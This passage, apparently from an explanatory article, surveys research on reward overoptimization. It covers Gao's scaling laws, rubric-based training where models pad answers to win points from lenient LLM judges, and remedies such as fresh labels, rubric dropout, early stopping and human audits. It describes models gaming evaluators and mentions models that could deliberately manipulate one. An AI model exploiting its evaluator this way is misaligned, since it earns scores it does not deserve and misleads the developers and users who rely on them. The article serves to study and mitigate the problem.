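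With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking from 60,000 responses reduces the gain to 0.66. Halving β would double the peak gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. If quality has a variance of 3 and independent, normally distributed noise has a variance of 1, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average 3 points better. Picking high-scoring responses would therefore still raise quality, though by less than the scores. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training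 data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Gold scores improved with larger reward models and with more labels, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The experiments used GPT-3 models, and the researchers warned that the curves might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate the evaluator.

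Quality can also decline when a system is trained without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, and used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so the models had probably learned to exploit more than length.

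### Training against a rubric

When a system is trained against an LLM judge with a rubric, the judge can misapply the criteria, or the criteria can leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three frontier models then checked the results with the same rubrics.

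Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medical / science) | Rejected share at first | Rejected share at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83% / 76% | 39% / 63% | 65% / 75% |
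| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% / 92% | 15% to 28% | No upward trend |

By the end of training, about two thirds of the new credit the weak judge gave was wrong by the panel's standard. The judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, and a developer who knew only that figure might have considered it good enough. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

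Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it was merely on the right topic.

The second kind of failure remained even with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

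The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their points rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. Adding material was therefore the easiest way to gain points, and longer answers contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation and that they trained only one model per setting. An automated panel made the overall comparisons, so its biases could account for some of the preference for the original model.

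Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a curve like Gao's when training against rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked it every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about twenty times as much. On difficult medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, every science answer reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

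The stronger judge's strictness alone couldn't have produced this divergence, because it would have lowered the scores throughout. The judge's errors could have changed as the answers changed, but the answers were repetitive, so this is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

### How well the remedies work

#### Fresh labels

Developers can collect new ratings of the trained model's responses and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, the gold score rises by

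β × d × ln k

If α and β stay the same in every round, the calculated gain for α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 5 rises from 3.39 with one round to 4.78 with four.

New labels help only if they add new information. Training on the same labels four times didn't change the gold score, while using four times as many labels improved it substantially. New ratings also can't correct a preference that all the raters share.

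#### Combining evaluators

Averaging several reward models makes it harder to exploit errors peculiar to one model, but it can't remove a bias that all the models share. Such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues that Yang and colleagues cite.

Evaluators with different kinds of standards should work better together than alone. An essay scored by both e-rater and a human rater can't succeed on rare words alone. In 2013, Zhang considered automated scoring too immature to provide the only score in a high-stakes test, but she also noted that some of the same tricks may influence human raters.

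#### Changing the criteria

A developer who sees models padding their answers can add a criterion against padding. This works for known failures, as ETS's detector did for BABEL, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training, because most other remedies act during training and leave the defects in place.

Yang and colleagues instead kept the rubric fixed but ignored a random part of it at each training step, so that no shortcut earned points every time. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Ignoring 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than using them all. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad was also slightly worse, perhaps because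 the model was learning to exploit those criteria.

The random method slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science questions, the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when training used the whole rubric. Stopping the whole-rubric run at its peak would have given 67.5%, about ten points more than the random method's late average.

#### Stopping earlier

Limiting optimisation is probably the most reliable of these remedies, but developers have to know when to stop. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the best stopping point must depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the reward model. Developers can't identify that point from the training score, which usually keeps rising after quality has peaked.

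Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original responses. In Gao's experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model answer with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The method takes little compute and is promising, but developers still need to check it on other models and rubrics.

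#### Auditing with people

Gao and colleagues measured the decline against a reward model, and the later studies measured it against stronger language models. None of these experiments used new human ratings to measure it. That was reasonable given the cost, but a stronger judge may share some of the training judge's biases, and the training could exploit those without anyone noticing.

A small audit can detect a large failure. If people preferred the original model's answers 78% of the time, as the panel did, 50 comparisons would give a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, which is enough to show that training had gone wrong. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split would take about 400 comparisons. The raters should see the latest answers without knowing which model wrote them, and at least some should judge without the rubric.
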